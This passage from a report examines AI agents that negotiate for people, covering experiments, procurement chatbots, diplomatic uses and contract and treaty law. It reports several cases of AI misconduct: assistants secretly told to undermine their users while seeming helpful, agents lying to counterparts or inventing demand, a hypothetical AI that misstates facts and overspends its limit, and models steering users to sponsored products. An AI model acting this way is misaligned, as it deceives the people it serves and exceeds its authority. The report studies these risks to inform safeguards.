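Bronevetsky (2026), in notes on a talk that Imas gave about the research, reports that the identity of the people behind the agents predicted 73 per cent of the variation in outcomes. Measured characteristics, including demographics and negotiating experience, accounted for about 17 per cent, and differences in the wording of the instructions accounted for 63 per cent. These figures overlap because a person's character affects what they write. The results also showed a gender gap, in the opposite direction to the gap between people who negotiated directly. The agents had no information about their principals' gender,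 so the gap must have come from the wording of the instructions.

Imas and colleagues call the ability to write effective instructions "machine fluency", and warn that it may become a new source of inequality. This complicates the hope that AI will help people who seldom negotiate. A first-time buyer might use the same model as the seller and still lose because the seller has had far more practice writing instructions. Using a better model made little difference in this experiment. Bronevetsky's notes raise the possibility that models trained specifically to negotiate will depend less on phrasing, which could narrow the gap.

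The results also suggest that two towns using the same software could get different deals. The person who drafts Millford's mandate could affect the price more than the choice of supplier does, and if the deal falls within the council's limit, it won't be obvious from the deal that the mandate was badly drafted.

### Whether people notice bad advice

An AI advisor or coach leaves the person in charge, which protects them only if they can recognise bad advice. There is little evidence on whether people can. Pan and colleagues found that AI agents sometimes misled their own users, but an LLM played those users, so the experiment can't show whether people would have noticed.

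In *Agentic AI and its Roles in Corporate Negotiations* (Voo, 2025), pairs of participants acted out a corporate negotiation, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet advising each person. One member of each pair did not know that their assistant had instructions to undermine them while appearing helpful. These participants consistently failed to detect the deception and were less successful in the negotiation.

This is weak evidence. It comes from a master's thesis with 43 participants, some of whom negotiated against an AI instead of receiving advice from one. The thesis reports an agreement rate of 95.7 per cent for those who negotiated against the AI, which fits 22 people out of 23. If that group had 23 people, only about ten people had the hostile assistant. They had no reason to suspect it, whereas a council might be more careful with a supplier that also worked for the irrigation district. But people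 also failed to notice losses in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, where the goods were real.

The timing of advice may affect how much damage it can do. In the chip game, people who had already decided whether to accept an offer kept to their decision 96 per cent of the time after hearing from the coach, even when it recommended the opposite. By contrast, people sent most of the offers the advisor recommended without changing them. Those recommendations were generally good, so nobody knows how many bad ones people would have sent. Still, a council that doubted its supplier's loyalty would probably be safer writing its own offer and then asking for comments, although it would also ignore much of the good advice.

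## Trials with real stakes and systems in use

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco had the company's Claude models trade belongings with one another on their behalf. The goods were real and ranged from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. Anthropic published the results of this experiment, Project Deal, in April 2026.

Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions and gave each agent $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system, and no person could intervene or veto a deal. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the participants met to exchange the goods. Anthropic says it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way outside an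 experiment.

The agents knew little about the people they represented. One bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, excused a late reply by saying it had been busy moving house. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person chatting online, which is also the most likely explanation for Cicero's claim to have a girlfriend.

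### The same goods, sold by two models

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people, goods and instructions. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants did not know that the models differed. The real market was one of the two where everybody had Opus, but participants learned which it was only after a survey.

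Anthropic assigned the models to users at random, and every item was on offer in all four markets, so it could compare prices for the same item under different models. Simply comparing the prices that Opus and Haiku users got could have been misleading, because one group might have owned better things. One broken folding bike, for example, went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic averaged such differences over the 161 items that sold at least twice, and separated the effect of the seller's model from that of the buyer's.

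The table shows what a participant gained by having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Price received as seller | $2.68 more | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 less | 0.015 |
| Deals completed | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Satisfaction with each deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

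Someone who sold three items and bought three through Haiku would have lost about $15, a lot in a market where the median price was $12. The difference in the number of deals may matter more, since participants averaged fewer than six deals per market. But Opus users may have taken some of their extra deals from Haiku users. The real market, where Opus represented everyone, closed fewer deals than the other three averaged (186 against 199), so there is no sign that stronger models increased the total number of deals.

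The price estimates are less reliable than the number of deals, because which items sold and who traded with whom were not random. Anthropic acknowledges that the estimates could be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities. It also reports that Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 in the table, probably because the two groups bought different things.

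### Why the losers did not notice

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair to both. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. These averages give no sign that Haiku users felt cheated, though some participants may still have thought their deals were unfair, since ratings in opposite directions would cancel out.

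They had little information to judge by. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 through Opus and $35 through Haiku, which had started at only $40. In an ordinary market, the owner would see only the $35. If that was above his minimum, he would have no reason to suspect that he could have had $30 more. A deal that an agent never finds is even harder to notice, because nothing shows that it was available.

The survey showed participants their results from all four markets, but they had ended up with different goods in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Some of the 11 may have been right, because getting a book you want can easily matter more than a few dollars. The comparison was also too small to detect a moderate preference, since at least 20 of the 28 would have had to choose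 Opus for a statistically significant result. Anthropic says it did not design the experiment to explain why people failed to notice their losses.

### What an agent learns in five minutes

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested more directly whether agents understood what their users wanted. According to the French technology site Clubic, 201 employees took part. Each brought a book, talked briefly to Claude about their taste in reading, and sent an agent to trade the book for one they would enjoy. Each employee also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared that ranking with the agent's.

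After a five-minute chat, agents ranking ten books agreed with their users about which book in a pair was better 61 per cent of the time. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for so short a conversation, but random guesses would have been right half the time. An agent that swapped one of these books for another it ranked higher would often have left its user worse off. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about their users, rather than because they traded badly.

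Anthropic then reran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions. Clubic reports that half the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half also had to try to make sure everyone went home with a book. The more cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often, yet the ruthless ones scored only 0.02 points more on Anthropic's measure. Agents using Opus scored 0.12 points more than agents using Haiku. Because the measure relied on Claude's ranking of the books, it shows how well agents pursued Claude's estimate of what their users wanted. Those estimates were often wrong, so the benefit to users could have been smaller than the scores suggest.

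Project Deal also found that instructions made little difference. Participants who asked for aggressive bargaining were not significantly more likely to sell their goods, and they did not pay less for what they bought. Their goods sold for about $6 more, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews.

Imas and colleagues found nearly the opposite: the wording of instructions explained most of the variation in results, and the choice of model explained little. The most likely reason is that Anthropic varied only a few aspects of the instructions, mostly the tone, while the participants in *Agentic Interactions* wrote their agents' whole strategy. The instructions in Anthropic's experiment probably also varied less in quality from person to person, because Claude conducted the interviews. An asking price is an instruction too, so Millford's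 council shouldn't conclude from these experiments that it can write its mandate carelessly.

Anthropic's volunteers were its own employees, who were unusually willing to trust Claude. This doesn't undermine the comparison between the models, because they were assigned at random, but it makes the markets friendlier than most. People might also watch their losses more closely if they were selling a house with their own money at risk. Anthropic sells the models it was testing, so it benefits if customers believe that a stronger one pays for itself. However, Liang and Xu also found that the stronger of two models from the same company had an advantage.

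### Bargaining with suppliers

Large companies already use AI to negotiate purchases from their suppliers. Much of the published evidence concerns Pactum, whose chatbot negotiates contracts. Its early customers included Walmart and the electrical distributor Wesco, according to Fortune (2021).

Walmart's pilot began with goods and services that it used but did not sell, such as shopping trolleys and vehicle maintenance. ProcureCon Supply Chain, citing an article in the *Harvard Business Review*, says that Walmart invited 100 small suppliers to negotiate. The chatbot reached agreement with 64 per cent of them, against a target of 20 per cent, and took 11 days on average. It saved 1.5 per cent of the spending it negotiated, or $1,500 on a $100,000 contract. A human buyer's time could easily cost more than that, so without the chatbot some of these negotiations might not have been worth attempting.

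Other claims are grander:

- Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* relays Pactum's statement that it helped Walmart negotiate with 2,000 suppliers simultaneously and save an average of 3 per cent. It also reports that about 75 per cent of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a person.
- Pactum says on its website that more than 50 large companies run $55 billion of spending through its software. It says that one of them, Honeywell, has conducted over 2,500 negotiations and improved its payment terms by 10 per cent.

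None of these figures comes from an independent source. Pactum sells the product, and the Walmart manager who had revived the project co-wrote the *Harvard Business Review* article. The figures also have no comparison group, so they don't show how much the chatbot added. Some suppliers might have given a 1.5 per cent discount in response to a standard letter asking for one. Walmart could have tested this by assigning similar suppliers at random to the chatbot, a human buyer or a letter.

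Even if the savings are accurate, they don't show that the negotiations created any surplus. A lower price for Walmart is a loss for its supplier unless the supplier gets something in return, such as a longer contract. Better payment terms for Honeywell presumably mean its suppliers wait longer to be paid. The suppliers' preference for the chatbot doesn't show that they gained from the negotiations, since Haiku's users in Project Deal were also content with their deals.

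Companies differ in how much control they give AI. MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* reports that at the shipping company Maersk, a human expert approves each final agreement. Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom have used semi-autonomous systems for maintenance and operations contracts. Walmart lets AI settle the terms for restocking some frequently purchased, low-margin goods without human approval. In such purchases, one bad deal costs little, and the company can correct its instructions before the next. Political agreements are much rarer and harder to undo, so Walmart's experience is a poor argument for removing human approval from them.

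### What diplomats have used AI for

Diplomats use AI mostly for office work. KIOS's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025) reports that foreign ministries around the world have adopted it for tasks such as speech-writing, and that Britain was working on using it to plan negotiation scenarios. Vaswani's *AI can't broker peace* reports that the US State Department uses it to translate and summarise documents. It also describes how Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, built himself a "second brain", a searchable collection of speeches, transcripts and other material. He insists that diplomats remain accountable for work they delegate.

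During the Libyan peace process in late 2020, the United Nations used a platform called Remesh to gather and analyse the views of thousands of citizens for the mediators. It worked on basic mobile phones and in local dialects, so it could reach people whom ordinary consultations might have missed. Remesh did not negotiate on anyone's behalf.

Strategic Headwinds, a program CSIS built for talks on ending the war in Ukraine, comes closer to negotiating. UNIAN's *Моделі ШІ можуть допомогти Україні та РФ укласти мирну угоду*, which relays a report in *The Economist*, describes how it works. The program draws on 374 past peace agreements, expert data and press coverage of each side's position. A user enters their priorities, and the program drafts an agreement and estimates how acceptable the main parties would find its terms.

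Mark Freeman, who directs the Institute for Integrated Transitions in Spain, told KIOS that such a tool could support conflict resolution. He argues that negotiators often aim for a comprehensive settlement when a quick framework agreement or limited ceasefire would work better. A program that finds a few points of overlap would suit that approach.

The program's estimates deserve more caution than its drafts. Governments have good reason to overstate their limits in public, so a program that relies on press coverage may conclude that no deal is possible when one is. A collection of signed agreements also leaves out failed talks, which makes it hard to learn which terms cause talks to fail.

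In November 2026, Vladimir Putin's envoy Kirill Dmitriev said that a negotiator could ask AI to draft a diplomatic agreement and then ask it how the text could better reflect Russia's position. Reports differ on whether he was describing his own work. TSN's *Спецпосланник Путина раскрыл, как использует ИИ для соглашений и переговоров* says he uses AI this way himself. Gândul's *Emisarul de pace al lui Putin, Kirill Dmitriev, mizează pe inteligența artificială* says he spoke in general terms and did not say whether he had used it in the Ukraine talks. Gândul's version is safer because the remarks that both outlets quote are general.

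Drafting can matter a great deal. A year earlier, the United States had proposed a 28-point peace plan for Ukraine. Gândul cites a Reuters report that the plan was based on a document Russians had written, and European and Ukrainian leaders objected that the plan favoured Moscow. Nobody has shown that AI played a part in the drafting, but the episode suggests why an envoy would want help with the wording.

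None of these accounts describes an AI exchanging offers with another government on a state's behalf, and there appears to be no publicly documented case as of late 2026. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because governments keep much of their negotiating secret and an official could let an LLM write his messages without telling anyone.

An LLM that drafts treaty language can also end up negotiating. If envoys on both sides sent their LLMs' drafts unchanged, as people mostly did with the advisor's offers in the chip-trading game, the two LLMs would be doing much of the bargaining.

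### When one side has the better negotiator

If better agents cost more, richer people will tend to get better terms. Clubic reports that OpenAI offers its "dots", agents that run on its GPT-6 Astra model, only to subscribers on two of ChatGPT's paid plans. Someone with a weaker agent may lose a little in each deal, and if they don't notice, they have no reason to switch agents.

Competition between suppliers may not solve this. Shahidi and Rusak expect users to choose agents partly by weighing the quality of an agent's decisions against the effort it saves. Users can easily tell how much effort an agent saves, but Project Deal suggests that they struggle to judge how well it bargains. A company could therefore sell a convenient agent that bargains badly. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, also warns of greater inequality. It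 considers auctions as one way for AI agents to divide resources fairly.

The makers of these agents also decide much of how they behave. Clubic, citing the *Financial Times*, says that Anthropic has consulted law firms about when an agent should check back with its user during a negotiation and how much it should distrust the other side's agent. Anthropic has also considered having users sign a mandate. France's competition authority wants open standards for trade between agents, so that no dominant company can set the rules alone.

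Michelle Vaccaro, who led the competition in which warm agents did well by closing more deals, thinks such agents could help people who lack the time or money to hire a negotiator. She also warns that the best agents could reinforce existing advantages if they go first to the wealthy. Both could happen in the same deal. Suppose Millford would never have opened talks without software, and its cheap agent secures $60,000 of the $200,000 surplus while Eastbrook's better one takes $140,000. The deal is unequal, but Millford is still $60,000 better off than if it had bought water from the tankers.

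This argument fails if the weaker party would have made a deal anyway. A small firm that already sells trolleys to Walmart gains nothing from the chatbot if it mainly lowers the price. In the supplier negotiations described above, the large buyer brought the AI. The hope that AI will help weaker parties depends on suppliers, tenants and small towns having their own agents. Project Deal can't show how much such agents help, because all its participants had one.

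A small state could benefit more than most companies. A delegation of three can't read every document at a large conference, but software could summarise the texts and draft amendments overnight. Balakrishnan built his system with open-source software, so a ministry may not need the most expensive tools. However, Singapore has money and technical expertise that many small states lack.

Large states have other advantages. According to UNIAN, the University of California, Berkeley, is building an adviser trained on US National Security Council documents going back to 1951, and few governments have comparable records in a form software can use. Governments without their own AI companies may also have to rely on foreign ones. If the company is based in the country they are negotiating with, sharing a reservation value with its model could be a serious risk.

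Equally good negotiators would still reach unequal agreements if one side had a better alternative to a deal. If the irrigation district raised its offer to $450,000, no argument from Millford's system could get the water for $400,000. The town might gain more by using the software to look for other sellers, such as the forty upstream farms. If the farms could supply the same water for $350,000, Millford could refuse to pay Eastbrook more than that, even if Eastbrook had the better negotiator.

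## Contract law: who is bound by a deal an AI makes

Suppose Millford's cannery tells an AI negotiator to buy a second-hand water treatment unit for no more than $60,000. A dealer's AI offers one. It writes that the unit has run for 2,000 hours, although the service record shows 9,000. It also writes that the dealer can't take less than $70,000, although the dealer would take $35,000. The cannery's AI accepts at $70,000, and nobody at either company reads the exchange until the invoice arrives. The unit is worth $40,000, and would be worth $65,000 if it had run for only 2,000 hours.

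The cannery's manager complains that her own software overspent and that the dealer's software misled it. The second complaint is much more likely to get her money back.

### Whether there is a contract

In most of the United States, the manager could not successfully argue that nobody agreed to the terms just because no person at either company had seen them. Under section 14 of the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, two parties' programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine, so the cannery showed it by giving the software its instructions and setting it to work.

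Every state except New York has adopted UETA, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act applies only if both parties have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer that agreement from their conduct. It also covers governmental business, so it could apply to a town that buys water through an AI agent, though not to a treaty. UETA removes the objection that no human took part, but leaves the rest of contract law unchanged, including the rules on fraud and mistake.

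The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) took the same position in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024. A model law is a template with no force until a country enacts it. The published text and guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) expressly cover systems that can respond differently to the same input, as LLMs often do. UETA's drafters assumed that a program could act only within its preset instructions, but they foresaw programs that would learn from experience and suggested that courts could then adapt the law's definitions.

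### Whom it binds

UETA's term for such software, "electronic agent", is misleading. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else and under their control, and Riedl and Desai point out that software makes no such agreement. The Commissioners describe an electronic agent as a tool and say that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results.

Treating an AI agent as its user's tool can be harsher on the user than the law of agency. If a human buyer had exceeded the $60,000 limit, the deal would usually bind the cannery only if the cannery had given the dealer reason to think the buyer was allowed to spend that much. A job title such as "purchasing manager" might be enough. Otherwise, the cannery could refuse the deal, and the dealer would have to pursue the buyer. If the buyer is an AI that the law treats as the cannery's tool, the cannery may not have this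 defence.

Under Article 7 of the Model Law, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding to whom an automated message is attributed. Otherwise, it is attributed to the person who used the system to send it, even if the result was unexpected. UNCITRAL's guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In this example, that is mostly the cannery, even though another company built the software and runs it.

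Article 8 offers a possible escape, but each country can decide whether to include it. It prevents the dealer from relying on an automated act if two conditions hold:

- The cannery could not reasonably have expected the act.
- The dealer knew, or should have known, that the cannery did not expect it.

The cannery would probably fail on both conditions. LLMs have repeatedly exceeded their budgets in experiments, so a court could find that the manager should have expected it. The dealer also had no way of knowing the limit, unless the cannery's AI disclosed it, as some buyers' agents did in *The Automated but Risky Game*. Disclosing the limit would help the cannery's legal case, though it would weaken its bargaining position. If the AI had agreed to pay $700,000, the cannery would have a much better case on both.

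### Mistake, and whose knowledge counts

A party can sometimes escape a contract because it made a serious mistake and the other side knew or should have known. UETA also has a special rule for people who make an error while dealing with a machine. Suppose the manager had bought the unit herself and accidentally ordered two. If the dealer's system gave her no chance to correct the error, she could cancel by promptly telling the dealer and returning the goods unused. This rule covers only human errors, so when software makes the error, the ordinary law of mistake applies, and a court may have to decide what a company knew when only its program took part.

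The best-known case on this point is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it automatically, using a program that its owner, Maxime Boonen, had written in 2016. Quimbee's *B2C2 Ltd. v. Quoine Pte. Ltd* explains that Boonen included "deep prices" to cover the company's risks in uncertain markets.

In April 2017, a fault at the exchange Quoine stopped its own program from placing orders, which left very few offers on the market. The platform then calculated that some customers no longer had enough security for their loans. It automatically closed their positions by buying ether from B2C2 at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the going rate of about 0.04 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

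The trial court accepted that the customers had honestly believed the platform would prevent such trades. It judged whether B2C2 knew of their mistake by looking at what its programmer, Boonen, had known and intended, as Kingsley Napley describes. The Court of Appeal took the same approach and ruled four to one that Quoine had broken its contract by reversing the trades. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the test was whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the program's offer, and had acted to take advantage of this. Boonen did not meet that test, so the trades remained binding.

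The trial judge considered only what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. The appeal judges also considered what he learned between then and the trades. Under their approach, someone who writes an innocent program, then discovers that it is exploiting other people's errors and lets it continue, can't rely on having meant well at the start.

This reasoning is difficult to apply to an LLM. B2C2's program always did the same thing in the same circumstances, so its programmer's thinking was a reasonable guide to what its offers meant. The engineers who trained the dealer's model had probably never thought about water treatment, and the dealer wrote only a few lines of instructions. A court would most naturally look at what the dealer knew, because the dealer chose those instructions and could have monitored the talks. UNCITRAL considered a rule for inferring a party's state of mind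 from the system's design and the circumstances of its use, but left the matter to judges.

Lord Mance, who dissented in *Quoine*, asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have recognised at once that something had gone badly wrong. This test may suit LLMs better because it doesn't depend on what a programmer had in mind.

Neither test would release the cannery from the contract. The dealer didn't know about the spending limit, and a price $5,000 above what the unit seemed to be worth is not an obvious error.

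### False facts and lawful bluffs

The manager's complaint about the hours is stronger. In American contract law, a party can generally cancel a contract if a false statement about an important fact led it to agree and it was justified in relying on the statement. This is true even if the speaker didn't know the statement was false. The cannery could probably return the unit and recover its $70,000 without proving that anyone meant to deceive it.

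The dealer might reply that the software made the statement, not the company. Air Canada made a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt booked a flight after his grandmother died in November 2022. The airline's chatbot told him that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare afterwards, within 90 days. Lerners notes that the chatbot's message linked to a page that contradicted it, and that Moffatt did not read the page.

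The airline refused to pay. The tribunal member took the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and rejected the idea (Law360, *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*). He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate, and that customers don't have to check one part of a company's website against another. He awarded Moffatt $650.88, essentially the difference between the two fares (Mondaq, *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*).

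This result was sensible but has limited authority, because the tribunal is not a court, as Business Law Today points out. The case also concerned wrong information about a fixed policy, not a negotiation. There appears to be no widely reported ruling from 2025 or 2026 on terms that an LLM negotiated.

Unlike Moffatt, who read the chatbot's message himself, the cannery would have to show that the false figure led its software to agree, because only the software read the dealer's message. With an LLM, this may be testable. If both suppliers had kept the same models, an expert could rerun the negotiation a hundred times with the true figure. If the cannery's AI refused to pay $70,000 in nearly every run, the false figure probably caused the purchase. If it still paid that price in nearly every run, the dealer could argue that the false statement made no difference.

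The dealer's claim that it couldn't take less than $70,000 was also false, but the law is much more tolerant of such claims. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1 forbids lawyers to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to others while representing a client. But according to the official comment, negotiators don't ordinarily regard a statement as one of material fact if it estimates value or describes what a party intends to accept as a settlement. The rule applies only to lawyers, but courts often draw a similar line in ordinary contract disputes, so the cannery is unlikely to get out of the deal because of this bluff.

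A small change in wording could make the bluff unlawful. If the dealer's AI had invented another buyer offering $68,000, it would have made a false claim about a fact. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had allegedly invented a rival's offer to get a higher rent. LLM sellers sometimes make such claims without being told to, as the sellers in *EvoEmo* did when they exaggerated demand. A dealer that instructs its AI only to "bargain hard" can't assume the AI will do so lawfully.

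Intent matters if the cannery alleges fraud, which can lead to higher damages. The cannery must then show that someone knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. It is unclear whether the software can know anything in this sense. The developer's staff had never heard of the unit, and the dealer's staff never saw the message. But a dealer could well be reckless if it withheld the service record from its AI, knowing that the AI tended to make up missing figures.

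In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue for holding AI programs to objective standards, such as reasonable care, so that the people responsible for them can't escape liability on the grounds that a machine has no intentions. This seems the better approach, since victims suffer the same loss whether or not anyone meant to cause it.

### Who pays

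If the cannery returns the unit, the dealer must repay the $70,000. If the cannery needs the water and keeps the unit, the compensation depends on the legal claim:

- If it sues for breach of warranty, a binding assurance about the goods, it would usually get the difference between the unit's value as described and its real value. This is $65,000 − $40,000 = $25,000.
- If it sues for negligent misrepresentation, it would usually get the difference between the price and the real value, which is $70,000 − $40,000 = $30,000.

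The cannery's AI would have overpaid by the $5,000 difference even if the description had been true. Under the first claim, the cannery bears that loss.

Suppose the unit really had run for only 2,000 hours. The cannery has still spent $10,000 more than it authorised, but it has no claim against the dealer. Software can't repay the excess as a human agent might have to, so the cannery would have to claim against the software's supplier. The Model Law leaves such claims to other law, and suppliers' terms of service often limit them.

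There is a good argument for making the supplier share the loss, because it can test a model in thousands of negotiations and the cannery can't. But the cannery chose to let the software close a deal without anyone's approval. A fair rule might depend on what the supplier told customers. If it advertised a firm spending limit, it should pay when the limit fails. The cannery has a weaker case if the supplier warned customers to approve each purchase.

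### A duty of loyalty or better software

A worse possibility is that the cannery's AI chose this dealer because the dealer pays the AI's supplier a commission. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, call parties with this kind of hidden influence "shadow principals". They can include the developer, advertisers and the platform the AI runs on.

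Some evidence suggests that LLMs can serve such interests. *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, 2026) cites a study from the University of Washington and Princeton in which most models steered users towards expensive sponsored products when identical ones were available for less. It also reports that Walmart customers who used its AI assistant spent about 35 per cent more than those who did not. That figure is weaker evidence, because people who planned to buy more may have been more likely to use the assistant.

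Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, propose making the companies that develop and deploy consumer agents fiduciaries, which means that they would have to act in the user's best interests. The duty would have four parts:

- Disclose commissions and other business relationships that could influence the agent.
- Do not steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm them.
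- Use the data collected during a task only for that task, unless the user consents to something else.
- Get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

Genasci Smith and colleagues think courts are unlikely to create this duty on their own, because agency law requires the principal to control the agent directly. Congress would have to legislate. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, still a discussion draft in August 2026, would require providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and would prohibit agents from benefiting their providers at the user's expense. Both proposals focus on consumers, so a cannery or a town council might not benefit from either.

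*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) takes a more technical approach. It treats agency law as a list of harms and looks for ways to prevent them with software. Much of its answer relies on application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. The cannery's AI can pay someone only by sending a request to a payment system, which can reject any amount over $60,000, whatever the LLM has written. This control makes the payment impossible, rather than relying on fear of the consequences to deter overspending, as with a human employee.

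Blocking the payment is too late if the AI has already accepted in writing, because the cannery may still be bound by the contract and would breach it by not paying. A separate program should therefore check the price before it sends the AI's acceptance. This program can check only what it can measure, so it would catch the $70,000 but not the false hours.

Technical controls are also a poor answer to disloyalty, because the company that designs them may be the one that earns the commission. Desai and Riedl acknowledge that current computer science lacks duties of loyalty, and want developers to include them when they train models to follow human values. They share much of Genasci Smith and colleagues' aim, but the two groups disagree mainly about whether companies will do this without a legal duty. There is little reason to expect it from companies that profit from steering their users.

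Such a duty would still be hard to enforce. The participants in Project Deal failed to notice that a weaker agent was losing them money, and customers would find a disloyal one just as hard to notice. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore don't want to rely on private lawsuits and also propose that companies report serious incidents to the FTC.

Loyalty would not protect the other side either. When the dealer's AI understated the hours, it served the dealer's interest in a higher price. The rules against misrepresentation would therefore be necessary even if every AI negotiator were perfectly loyal.

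### Disclosure, logs and signed mandates

Some laws already require companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. The EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. California prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Eastbrook's clerk could benefit from such rules. The cannery probably couldn't, because its software dealt with the dealer's software, so there was no person to inform.

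Logs would be more useful to it, because a complete log would show what the dealer's AI wrote and whether the AI had access to the service record. UNCITRAL discussed a rule on disclosing such information but left the matter to other laws, and acknowledged that suppliers might keep some of the information confidential. The parties can make their own arrangements in advance. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for businesses in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, though the European Law Institute had not approved the May 2026 draft.

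Another proposal is to give each agent a digital credential that the other side can check. Genasci Smith and colleagues want it to show who the user is, which company controls the agent and what the user has authorised. This would work well for a bank that receives a request to move money, but in a negotiation it could reveal the cannery's limit before the haggling began. A safer version would show only the kind of purchase the agent can make, and confirm once, at the end, that the agreed price is within its authority. If the dealer could check as many prices as it liked, it could find the limit by trial and error.

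Anthropic considered a simpler document, a signed mandate, when it consulted law firms. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, which relays the *Financial Times* report of October 2026, says that the company wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a reasonable outcome. Much like a power of attorney, the mandate would confirm the agent's task and the rules it must follow. It was only under consideration, and The Insider reports that Anthropic declined to comment.

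Realtid also reports that Anthropic's researchers suggest AI agents may need certification, as stockbrokers need licences. The researchers would also test whether an agent had understood its client. That test could be hard to pass, since the agents in Project Swap often misjudged which books their users would prefer.

A signed mandate would give the cannery good evidence against its supplier if the software exceeded a written limit, but it would help little against a dealer who had never seen it. To protect itself against dealers, the cannery could tell each one at the start that no deal is final until the manager confirms it in writing. This would reveal nothing about her limit, and a dealer who knew the condition could not reasonably treat the software's acceptance as final. The manager could then reject the $70,000 price and ask for the service record before the cannery was committed.

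## Treaties and political agreements: authority and responsibility

Software can probably commit the cannery to a price that nobody there approved, but it can't commit a state in the same way. Suppose the river past Millford crosses a border, with the town in Norland and the reservoir in Ostria. Norland wants a guaranteed flow each August and would help pay for a new dam in return. The two governments need a treaty, and both foreign ministries use AI negotiators to prepare it.

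The main rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which covers written agreements between states. The United States has never ratified it but treats many of its rules as binding custom. The table traces the river treaty from mandate to ratification.

| Stage | What an AI could do | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Estimate what each concession is worth | The cabinet, which sets the aims and limits |
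| Talks | Draft and send proposals | The ministry that uses the AI |
| Settling the text | Compare versions and translations | The representatives who adopt the text |
| Signature | Nothing that the convention provides for | The representative who signs |
| Ratification | Explain the text to legislators | The government, and the legislature if its consent is necessary |

### Who can commit a state

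A state normally authorizes someone to represent it by issuing a document called full powers. Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a representative needs this document to adopt a treaty's text or consent to be bound by it, unless the circumstances show that the states did not intend to require it. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers never need it. Ambassadors can adopt the text of a treaty with their host country without it, but they need it to consent to be bound. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, which the convention closely follows, describe full powers as the "fundamental safeguard" that assures each side's representatives of the other's authority.

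Article 7 does not restrict who may exchange proposals beforehand, so software can do it. For the later steps it refers throughout to a person, which in the 1960s would not have meant a program. A determined government could point to Article 11, which lets states express consent by any means they agree on. Norland and Ostria could perhaps agree that matching messages from their two systems will bind them. But people with authority would have to make that agreement first, and the commitment would come from those people.

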